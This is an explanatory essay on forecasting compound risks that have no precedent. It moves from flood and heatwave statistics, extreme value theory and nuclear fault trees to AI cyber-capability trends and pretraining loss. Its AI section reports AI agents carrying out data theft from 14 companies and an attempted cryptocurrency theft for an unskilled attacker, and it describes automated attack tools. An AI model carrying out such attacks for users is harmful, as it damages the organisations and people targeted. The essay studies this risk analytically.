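# Forecasting compound AI risks that have no historical precedent

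## What a compound risk without precedent is

A compound risk is the possibility of harm from several conditions that occur together. Floods are the standard example. A town's defences may hold against a swollen river or a high sea alone, but fail when both occur at once. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry about similar combinations, in which an AI system gains a new ability, somebody wants to use it to do damage, and the defence that should have stopped them fails. Some of these combinations have never happened, so nobody can look up how often they occur, yet governments and AI companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

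Forecasters have two main ways to estimate such a risk. They can extend the pattern of past events, or they can model the event from its parts. Which works better depends a good deal on what is missing from the historical record.

### Risk, probability and harm

Risk analysts still use a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew up with nuclear power among their main examples. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible event therefore gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

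R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose a town's analysts list three possible floods for the coming year: one that damages 10 houses (5% probability), one that damages 100 (1%), and one that damages 1,000 (0.1%). If at most one can happen in a year, the chance of damage to at least 100 houses is 1.1%, and the chance of any flood damage is 6.1%. The risk curve plots the probability of at least a given amount of damage against that amount. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this curve to the common practice of multiplying probability by consequence. Multiplying gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for one certain death, though nobody would plan for the two in the same way.

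The town's list becomes a probability distribution once it includes the 93.9% chance of no damage. A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, also describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. The tail of the distribution contains the extreme, improbable outcomes, in this case the flood that damages 1,000 houses. Data are scarcest in the tail, and a century of records would most likely contain no flood of that size.

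A probability can have a clear meaning even for an event that has never happened, though the number may still be badly wrong. Kaplan and Garrick separated frequency, which people count over repeated trials, from probability, which measures a state of confidence. They fixed the scale with a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Giving a one-off event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as someone drawing a coupon blindfold would be of getting number 632 or lower.

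### Compound events

Climate scientists have done most of the work of defining compound events. In *Changes in Climate Extremes and their Impacts on the Natural Physical Environment* (2012), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined them as two or more extreme events that happen at once or in succession, extreme events whose background conditions amplify the impact, or events that are not extreme on their own but have an extreme result when they combine. The contributing conditions can be unremarkable. When heavy rain falls on wet soil, for example, the soil may be wet only because several days in a row were somewhat rainier than average.

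Leonard, Westra and colleagues (2014) rejected this division in *A compound event framework for understanding extreme impacts*. According to *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025), they considered its boundaries artificial because they neither followed from the physical system nor pointed to separate methods of analysis. They defined a compound event as "an extreme impact that depends on multiple statistically dependent variables or events". The analyst instead starts from the harm and works back to the combination that produced it, which need not include anything extreme. Leonard and colleagues added that a compound event depends partly on who defines the impact, so a farmer and a harbour master might reasonably draw up different lists of compound events for the same storm.

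Their definition requires the variables involved to be statistically dependent, meaning that the value of one changes the probabilities for the other, as when a single storm brings both a high sea and heavy rain. Brett and colleagues point out that this excludes harm from independent events, such as successive downpours with different atmospheric causes. A 2018 revision by Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues dropped the condition, and the IPCC has since adopted the revision.

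A compound event is one whose harm comes from several conditions occurring together, none of which has to be extreme on its own. This definition is useful for AI misuse because it doesn't specify whether the conditions depend on one another. Nobody knows in advance whether a new AI ability will attract new attackers or only help those who would have tried anyway.

### Three kinds of missing precedent

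An event can only be unprecedented relative to some record. *More than Magnitude* (Heinrich, Stephens and Coughlan de Perez, 2024) reviewed 406 articles that apply the word to weather and water, and found that only 158 gave a place or period for comparison. It recommends asking "unprecedented how, where, since when, and for whom". For example, a hazard may be unprecedented for refugees who have just moved to a region, even if their neighbours know it well.

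Most of those articles used the word to describe magnitude. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the IPCC's 2021 climate assessment, Allan, Arias and colleagues list five ways an extreme can be new: its size, frequency, location, timing, or combination with other extremes. A forecaster can manage with fewer categories, based on how much past events still help with prediction.

When an event is larger than any on record, the past contains smaller versions of it, and the forecaster must judge how far the pattern extends. When familiar parts combine in a new way, the forecaster has data on each part but none on the combination. Wildfire in a part of the Arctic that rarely burned before is an example of a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar setting. When the harm comes from a new mechanism, past cases came from a different process and may mislead. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming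 climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mild version of this problem in rainfall. Some rain comes from weather fronts and some from convection, in which warm air rises and builds storm clouds. If convection produces extreme amounts more readily, as the paper assumes for illustration, then years of frontal rain reveal little about the worst convective storm.

A heatwave can be extreme in its size and also in how it combines with other conditions. Fischer and colleagues call an event record-shattering when it beats the old record by a large margin, typically more than one standard deviation (a measure of how far the yearly maxima usually stray from their average). The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave is one of their examples. They also describe the German growing season of 2018, when heat and dryness broke records together. Someone who studied only that season's temperatures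 would have missed much of the danger to crops.

The flood from river and sea can be both an event of record size and a new combination of familiar events. Suppose a sea wall stands 3 metres above the normal water level. The highest surge on record added 2 metres and the highest river flow also added 2 metres, but on different days, and the water at the wall has never risen by more than 2.2 metres. One night, a surge and a river flow that would each add 1.6 metres arrive together. If the two simply add, the water rises by 3.2 metres and comes over the wall, although neither the river nor the sea has reached its own record. An analyst who works from the gauge at the wall sees a record rise, while a colleague who works from the river and the tide tables sees a new combination. The colleague is better placed to forecast the flood, because there are plenty of past observations of rivers and seas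 at 1.6 metres and none of water at 3.2.

The third case is an attack by people who could not have mounted it without AI. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) describes one such attack, which the security group OALABS Research investigated. An amateur gave vague, misspelt instructions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He obtained data from at least 14 companies, and tried but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) covers software that automates such attacks for people with minimal computer skills. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News that these tools exploit familiar kinds of weakness rather than new ones.

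If Meyers is right, the attack is mainly a new combination of old weaknesses and old motives with a person who until recently would have lacked the skill. Such an attack can also be new in scale, since the tools work faster and against more targets than any human could. It is less clear whether AI also brings a new mechanism. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems can generate paths to failure that appear in no standard diagram of how a system breaks down. An attack along such a path could be new in all three ways. The amateur's attack is now a precedent, but only for thefts of roughly that scale. It is much less useful for forecasting an attack by equally unskilled people that did a thousand times the damage.

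### Capability, misuse and harm

An attack of this sort combines two hazards. A capability hazard is the possibility of harm from what an AI system can do. A misuse hazard is the possibility that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025) also define misuse by intent in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and note that the system may be working exactly as designed. A hazard is only a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to a passenger on a liner.

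Neither hazard alone determines the harm. A dangerous ability is not misused unless someone wants to exploit it, and a malicious person whose AI system cannot help can do only what he could have done unaided. Even together, the two may cause no harm. According to ABC News, one attack with ARTEX targeted 327 Microsoft accounts at up to 2,900 login attempts a minute, and Microsoft saw no successful logins. Attackers who used the same tool on South Korean financial institutions stole the personal information of 67,000 people. The Microsoft case suggests that would-be hackers need a weak target as well as intent, though Meyers said that intent is now all they need to succeed.

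Wisakanto and colleagues put the dependence into a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, the result is 0.009, or just under 1%. Making the capability certain raises the result only to 0.01. If defences weaken so that misuse succeeds half the time, the result rises tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.09. The formula doesn't measure how large the harm would be, so an analyst has to estimate that separately.

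Much current practice concentrates on the capability term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that the safety policies of leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. Developers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing AI systems. The paper adds that a benchmark score is an imperfect measure even of capability, since one score may reflect several abilities. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), does consider who might misuse a system and how. But its capability tests measure only how far the system has the relevant abilities, and the company must then decide what score should count as a warning of severe harm.

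### Ways of estimating the unseen

Statistical extrapolation means fitting a curve or probability distribution to past outcomes and using it to estimate values beyond them. The analysts in the flooded town would fit a distribution to the highest water level of each past year and use its tail to estimate the chance of a 3.2-metre rise. They could do this without a theory of rivers or tides, but they would need a record of the outcome they want to forecast and some reason to think that the distribution continues in the same way beyond the levels they have seen.

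Mechanistic simulation computes outcomes from a model of an event's parts and how they act on one another. For the town, the model might simply add surge and river flow and compare the total with the height of the wall. Analysts usually run such a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For each imaginary year, a computer draws a surge and a river flow, with probabilities that match how often they occur separately and together, and records whether the water tops the wall. If it does in 400 of 100,000 imaginary years, the estimate is 0.4% a year, even though no such flood has ever happened. The estimate is reliable only if the model meets four premises about its parts, their relations, their dependence on one another and the completeness of the list of pathways.

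Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people with relevant knowledge. Experts can judge the final risk directly, without a model, or supply a model with numbers that no dataset contains. Murray and colleagues take the second approach because there are few data on harm from AI. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity in a model of an attack, then combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Wisakanto and colleagues are warier of precise figures for risks without historical precedent, and ask assessors only to choose among broad bands of likelihood and severity on order-of-magnitude scales.

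## Statistical extrapolation and what it assumes

The flooded town's analysts could fit many curves to their record of yearly high water. Most of the curves would give similar estimates for ordinary years but different ones for the unprecedented flood that the town cares about.

Extreme value theory limits which distributions can describe the largest (or smallest) of many observations, such as the hottest day of each year. Suppose the observations are independent and come from one unchanging process. If their maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable distribution as the number of observations grows, that distribution must belong to the generalised extreme value (GEV) family. An analyst who accepts those conditions needs to estimate only three numbers.

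### The generalised extreme value distribution

In the notation of Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, the probability that a year's maximum Y is no higher than some value y is:

P(Y ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, so raising it by one degree moves the whole distribution up by one degree. The scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail, which is long and has no upper limit when ξ is positive. When ξ is zero, the formula takes a limiting form in which the tail still has no upper limit but the probabilities shrink faster. When ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

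The limit comes from the square bracket. When ξ is negative the bracket shrinks as y rises, and it reaches zero at:

y = μ − σ/ξ

There the formula gives a probability of 1 that the maximum is no higher, which leaves a probability of zero for anything above.

An invented fit to a city's hottest day of the year has a location of 34 °C, a scale of 2 and a shape of −0.25. Its upper limit is 34 − 2/(−0.25) = 34 + 8 = 42 °C, so a day of 43 °C is impossible under this fit. The chance of a day above 38 °C in any one year is about 6%. Statisticians often express such a chance as a return period, the average wait between years that exceed the value, which here is 16 or 17 years. The return period is about 256 years for 40 °C and about 4,100 years for 41 °C.

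That last result depends heavily on the shape. Keeping the location and scale and changing only the shape gives:

| Shape | Upper limit | Return period of a day above 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 42 °C | infinite |
| −0.2 | 44 °C | about 3,100 years |
| −0.1 | 54 °C | about 170 years |
| 0 | none | about 55 years |

These fits hardly differ where there are plenty of data. The yearly chance of a day above 36 °C is 27% with the first shape and 31% with the last, and no one could reliably tell the two apart from a few decades of records.

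### What a fitted tail assumes

The analyst needs enough data, and even a long record may contain few extreme events. Under the invented fit, 70 years of measurements would contain about four years with a day above 38 °C, so the analyst could check that part of the curve against experience. But the record would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing even one day above 40 °C. Extrapolation works well when the record contains several events of the kind being forecast. An engineer who wants to know the temperature that a city exceeds once in 20 years therefore has little reason to simulate the atmosphere.

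The process must also stay the same, or the analyst must model its changes correctly. Summers are getting hotter, so Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, let the location parameter rise in proportion to the global mean temperature and held the scale and shape constant. This assumes that warming raises the temperature of the hottest years by the same amount as that of ordinary ones.

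Finally, the tail must keep the fitted form beyond the largest observation. The theory guarantees that form only in the limit of very many independent observations per year, but a summer has only about 90 days, and they are not independent because hot days tend to follow one another. A test of fit can show that the curve matches the years on record, but it cannot check the part the forecaster needs, because there are no observations there.

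### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, extreme heat hit the northwestern United States and western Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record, and a wildfire burned through it the next day. According to estimates collected by Philip and colleagues, the heat killed 619 people in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

Philip and colleagues averaged each day's maximum temperature over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, then took the highest value of each year. The record before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and the 2021 value was 39.7 °C. A GEV distribution fitted to the years up to 2020 described those years very well. It had a shape parameter of about −0.4 and an upper limit of about 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, which no summer could exceed under the fit. The 2021 value was more than 4 °C above that limit.

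They then tried two other fits. In one they again used only the data up to 2020 but rejected any curve whose upper limit lay below 39.7 °C. The shape parameter moved to about −0.2, the curve matched earlier years noticeably less well, and the heatwave still had a return period of at least 10,000 years. In the other they included 2021 in the data, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years, though anything above 100 years was consistent with the evidence. They adopted the 1,000-year figure but conceded that none of the three fits was fully satisfying. The figure describes the event reasonably well after the fact, but nobody could have calculated it in May 2021 because it depends on data from the heatwave itself.

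The heatwave may have been bad luck. It covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so something similar could have happened in roughly 60 areas of that size. Philip and colleagues calculate that a heatwave this rare for its location should strike somewhere on land about every 15 years. The event looks more unusual than it was because people study the place where it struck.

The other explanation is that a different process produced the heat, as when convection rather than a weather front brings the rain. Zhang and colleagues describe an unusual sequence in which moist air over the Pacific released heat as its vapour condensed, and the warmed air then sank over the Northwest, where compression heated it further. They also cite Emily Bercos-Hickey and colleagues, who found that at many stations, GEV fits that had been adequate failed a standard test once the 2021 temperatures were added to the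 records. However, Philip and colleagues found that the air circulation pattern was probably not exceptional. The evidence leans towards some change of process, but does not show how much of the heat that change accounts for.

Simulation did only somewhat better at judging how rare the event was. Zhang and colleagues report that McKinnon and Simpson searched many runs of a climate model for places whose temperatures had a similar statistical pattern. The model could produce heat as far above average as that of 2021, but only about once in 100,000 years. This improves on the station fits by making the event possible, but it is still a hundred times rarer than in the estimate that Philip and colleagues adopted. Either the region was extraordinarily unlucky or the model underestimates such heat. Weather forecasters had more success with the narrower task of predicting the extreme temperatures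 several days ahead from the state of the atmosphere at the time.

The statisticians' best reply is that the first fits did not use all the available information. Zhang and colleagues used records from 438 stations in the American part of the region, excluding temperatures from 2021, and improved the model in steps. When they fitted each station separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature exceeded the fitted limit at 38% of stations. Adding drought, the El Niño cycle and urban growth reduced the share to 28%, and making nearby stations have similar parameters reduced it to 10%. Finally, they used a copula, a function that describes how separate quantities vary together, to allow for one heatwave hitting many stations at once, and the share fell to 3.4%.

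Pooling helps because a single station has only about 70 yearly maxima from which to estimate the distribution's shape, while neighbouring stations have recorded much the same climate. Much of the original failure therefore came from not using the available data, rather than from extreme value theory itself. Even the remaining 3.4% overstates the problem, because those limits are central estimates. The 95% ranges for the limits reached or exceeded the 2021 temperature at every station.

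The repair is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. Zhang and colleagues knew which event their model had to accommodate, and they gave it the drought and El Niño conditions of summer 2021, which nobody fully knew beforehand. An earlier version without the measure of urban growth left 9.4% of stations above their limits, so much of the final gain depended on one added variable. The station data also did not cover British Columbia, where the heat was most intense.

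A model can also give an event a nonzero probability that is still wrong. For most stations, the pooled model gives a 5% to 30% chance of reaching the 2021 temperature in a year with the same conditions, whereas a 1,000-year event has about a 0.1% chance in any given year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for single stations, some of which had fairly ordinary heat, and the second is for a regional average. Still, they would lead a planner to choose very different safety margins.

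### Trends in AI capability

AI forecasters usually extend a trend over time rather than the tail of a distribution, but they too assume that the process behind the data will continue. One much-watched trend comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

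AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time d at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. A forecast that starts from a horizon of 16 minutes would reach just over 2 hours after two years using the first estimate, and more than 9 hours using the second.

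Two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored well above both lines. AISI had checked whether its estimate depended on any one model, and leaving out a single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check covered only models already in the data, so it could not show whether the trend would hold for later ones, just as the good fit to summers before 2021 had not shown whether it would hold for the heatwave.

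It is hard to say how far above the lines the two models are, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. This is benchmark saturation, the point at which AI systems solve nearly all of a test, so it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so its results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

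Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also measured the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Someone who had planned by the trend line would have expected Mythos Preview's level of capability about seven months too late, which may be tolerable for a decision that takes several years to carry out.

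The slope of such a line is also more reliable than its height. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the estimates of how long tasks take humans were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

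The trend is more useful for estimating how quickly ability is growing than for predicting when it will pass a particular threshold, because that date also depends on the height of the line. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

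### The break in pretraining loss

A measure without a hardest task would avoid saturation for longer. One candidate is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and average its errors:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

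The sum runs over all N tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score 0.69. This quantity is also called log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits these losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

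OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. A fall of that size would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. An analyst who extended the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have made a badly mistaken forecast despite having several years of data. Extending the later, steeper line may also mislead, since it covers less than a year and at most a handful of models.

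Whether the new rate will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to AI doing the research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that account. Thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

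If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, but if AI is increasingly improving its own successors, the fall could become even steeper. The 13 points are compatible with both explanations, so a forecaster also has to use knowledge of how the company builds its models, and the forecast is then no longer purely statistical.

There is a similar dispute about an earlier break. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and then took the lead. On this view, each company accelerated once, but the line through the best models makes it look as if one process keeps accelerating.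 Pooling weather stations worked because neighbouring stations share a climate, but pooling AI companies may mislead if they go through the same change at different times.

### From capability to harm

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan compared losses with scores on a capability index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

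Loss and capability measures can disagree about whether progress has sped up. OpenAI's loss figures broke their trend in 2026, while two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A forecaster can extend the loss trend to estimate when a model will reach that range, but still not know which attacks it would make possible.

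Forecasting harm from these abilities requires a further step. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole company networks, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. Those networks were small and undefended, and the attacker already had a way in. AISI states that its trend does not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems. Defenders have the same tools, and some report that recent models have made them much better at finding weaknesses.

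A steady trend in capability could accompany almost any trend in harm. Suppose an attacker's chance of success against a weak target doubles each year, while the number of weak targets halves as their owners repair them. If nothing else changes, the expected number of successful attacks stays flat, and a forecaster who assumed that harm grows in proportion to capability would forecast eight times too many after three years. Harm could also jump while capability grows smoothly. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes an expert 12 hours, a model limited to 6-hour tasks may be of little use to an amateur, but it may do the whole job once that limit doubles.

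To extrapolate harm directly, a forecaster would need a long record of comparable attacks and their losses, from a period in which attackers' methods and victims' defences changed little or in ways the model could represent. Some routine kinds of online fraud may come close to meeting these conditions, but attacks by unskilled people using AI agents do not, because the record is short and both the agents and the defences are changing over the period it covers.

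## Building an unseen event from its parts

An unrecorded event may still consist of parts that people have observed many times. The hydrologist Klemeš (1993), in *Probability of extreme hydrometeorological events*, proposed estimating extreme rain and floods from such parts. Engineers were using records of about fifty yearly maxima to estimate events with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, and he argued that no refinement of the fitted curves could supply information missing from the records.

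A longer record would not solve the problem. More years make the curve more precise, but they also make it less plausible that one unchanging process produced all the data. Klemeš noted that the climate may have been roughly stable for the past 20 years, but a 20,000-year record would reach back into the last ice age, when no water flowed in the river.

He also held that very high extremes come more from unusual combinations of causes than from unusually large causes. He cited historical evidence only in general terms and didn't count cases, so this is better treated as a working assumption than as a finding. If it is correct, we can learn more about extremes from ordinary storms than their rainfall totals suggest, because each storm shows values that its components can take, and those components could have occurred in other combinations.

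### Recombining forty years of rain

Klemeš tried the idea on Coquitlam Lake in British Columbia. He took the wettest day of each of the 40 years up to 1990 and described its rainfall with three components. Precipitable water (W) is the depth of rain that would fall if all the moisture in the column of air came down. Synoptic efficiency (Eₛ) measures how effectively the storm's converging winds turned that moisture into rain. Orographic efficiency (Eₒ) does the same for air that rose over the mountains. The day's rainfall P is then:

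P = (Eₛ + Eₒ) × W

If the moisture is 25 mm and the efficiencies are 1 and 3, all invented values, 100 mm of rain falls. The efficiencies can exceed 1 because a storm keeps drawing in moist air.

Dam engineers were already using a similar method. They combined the highest value of each component from a few of the largest storms and called the result the probable maximum precipitation. This gave them an amount of rain to design for but not its probability. Klemeš used all 40 days and every feasible combination, so he could count how often each amount of rain came up.

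Mixing the three components freely would give 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 combinations, but some of these are implausible. Meteorologists had reason to think that the moistest air rarely coincides with the most efficient lifting over mountains. The data agreed, with a correlation of −0.33 between the two (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Klemeš therefore separated the six days with the moistest air from the other 34, and combined moisture with orographic efficiency only within each group. He found no sign that synoptic efficiency depended on either of the others, so he let all 40 of its values combine with both groups:

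34 × 40 × 34 = 46,240

6 × 40 × 6 = 1,440

The total is 47,680 synthetic values of the yearly maximum. Respecting one dependence removed about a quarter of the 64,000 combinations.

The synthetic distribution agreed quite well with the 40 observed maxima, even though Klemeš had not fitted it to them. This is encouraging, but the observed maxima give frequencies only down to about 1 in 40, while the synthetic ones continue to 1 in 47,680. The agreement therefore covers only fairly ordinary rain, not the rarer amounts that matter to a dam engineer.

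Klemeš suspected his distribution was slightly too low, because the components could exceed their values on those 40 days. He built a second distribution from each component's highest value in each year, whatever day it fell on, and treated it as a rough upper bound. He thought the range between the two gave reasonable estimates of the rainfall with a yearly chance as low as 1 in 100,000.

He claimed to know only the order of magnitude of such a chance, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 might mean anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. This caution was sensible, because the estimate depends on how the data are weighted. The six days with the moistest air make up 15% of the record but only 3% of the synthetic values, because he apparently pooled the two groups without weighting them. Weighting each group by its share of the record would be equally defensible and would give the moistest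 air five times as much influence.

### The four premises

The calculation at Coquitlam Lake has a general form. Let *c* stand for one possible combination of conditions, and suppose that the combinations do not overlap. The probability of harm is then a sum over all of them:

P(harm) = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c)

This gives the right answer for an event that has never happened if four premises hold.

1. The parts are known. The analyst must know which conditions matter and what values they can take. The evidence may come from a close relative of the part in question. According to Paté-Cornell, the designers of the first nuclear power plants drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.
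2. Their relations persist in new conditions. P(harm | c) must stay valid for combinations that nobody has seen. The rainfall formula fits every recorded day automatically, because the efficiencies are ratios of rain to moisture. What Klemeš had to assume was that a storm would have been just as efficient with a different amount of moisture.
3. Their dependence is known. P(c) is the probability that the conditions occur together, which their separate frequencies do not determine. Two conditions that each occur 1% of the time coincide 0.01% of the time if they are independent, but 1% of the time if they always occur together.
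4. The list of pathways is complete enough. The sum must include every combination that contributes much to the total. Leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so an incomplete list makes the estimate too low if everything else is right.

All four premises are matters of degree, and they improve with knowledge of the subject. *Stochastic and Physics-Based Simulation of Extreme Situations* (Parey, Hoang and Bousquet, 2021) recommends physical simulation when there are too few observed extremes for statistics, and says it becomes more suitable as experts understand the phenomenon better. The methods below differ in how many of the premises they need and in who, or what, supplies them.

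### Fault trees and event trees

By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 years in total without melting any fuel. The government still wanted to know the chance of such an accident, and a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years estimating it. Their work became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which the Commission describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. The method now plays a major role in the Commission's regulation.

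Rasmussen's team explained the principle with poker. A player gets four of a kind about once in 4,000 hands, so the chance of getting it twice in a row is about 1 in 16 million. We can calculate this even if nobody has ever seen it happen. The team analyzed reactors the same way, breaking a rare accident down into failures that were common enough to have a record.

An event tree starts from an initial failure and traces what could happen next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, starts with a broken pipe in a reactor's cooling system. The plant then has to do five things: inject emergency cooling water, remove radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, remove heat from the building, keep recirculating the cooling water, and keep the building sealed. Each can succeed or fail, which gives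 2⁵ = 32 sequences.

Many of these sequences are impossible or make no difference. If injection fails, the core melts and the building eventually fails too, so recirculation no longer matters. Only the removal of radioactive material and the removal of heat can still either succeed or fail, which leaves four sequences. If injection works but heat removal fails, recirculation and the building both eventually fail. If injection and heat removal both work, three outcomes remain: recirculation fails and causes the building to fail, recirculation works but the building leaks, or recirculation works and the building stays intact. These four sequences can each occur with or without the removal of radioactive material, which makes eight. Knowledge of the plant has reduced 32 sequences to 12. The team then added a thirteenth for a loss of electric power, which would disable most of the safety systems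 together.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its events, each conditional on the events before it. In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and injection then fails 1 time in 100, the chance of both is 1 in a million per year. The team stressed that the tree does not assume independence, since the same system may be more likely to fail in one sequence than in another.

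A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the event tree by working backward from a failure to its causes. The safety systems lose power if either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that controls them fails. Since either failure is enough, the two meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities approximately add, so two chances of 0.001 make 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the public grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail. Causes that must occur together like this meet at an AND gate, where independent probabilities multiply. With invented chances of 0.02 for the grid and 0.05 for the generators, the probability of losing alternating current is 0.001. The analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in an event with known statistics, such as a valve sticking or an operator making a mistake.

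From thousands of such paths, Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year that one would melt down. The team then considered 140,000 combinations of possible release, weather and population, and estimated a 1 in 100 million chance per reactor per year that an accident would kill at least 1,000 people within a short time. They thought their probabilities for accidents of this kind might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

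Critics attacked these figures so strongly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an outside review in 1977. In its history of the study, the commission acknowledges that limited data made the calculations uncertain and that the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than they deserved. Reactor accidents since 1977 allow a partial check, but there have been too few to settle the matter.

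Trees need all four premises, and the analyst has to supply each one by hand. The premise about parts was the strongest, because pumps and valves had failure records from other uses. The team spent much of its effort on dependence, because one shared cause can defeat several safeguards. It also had a good physical argument for completeness, since a large release requires melted fuel and engineers had studied for decades how fuel can overheat. But the team admitted there was no way to prove it had found every important sequence.

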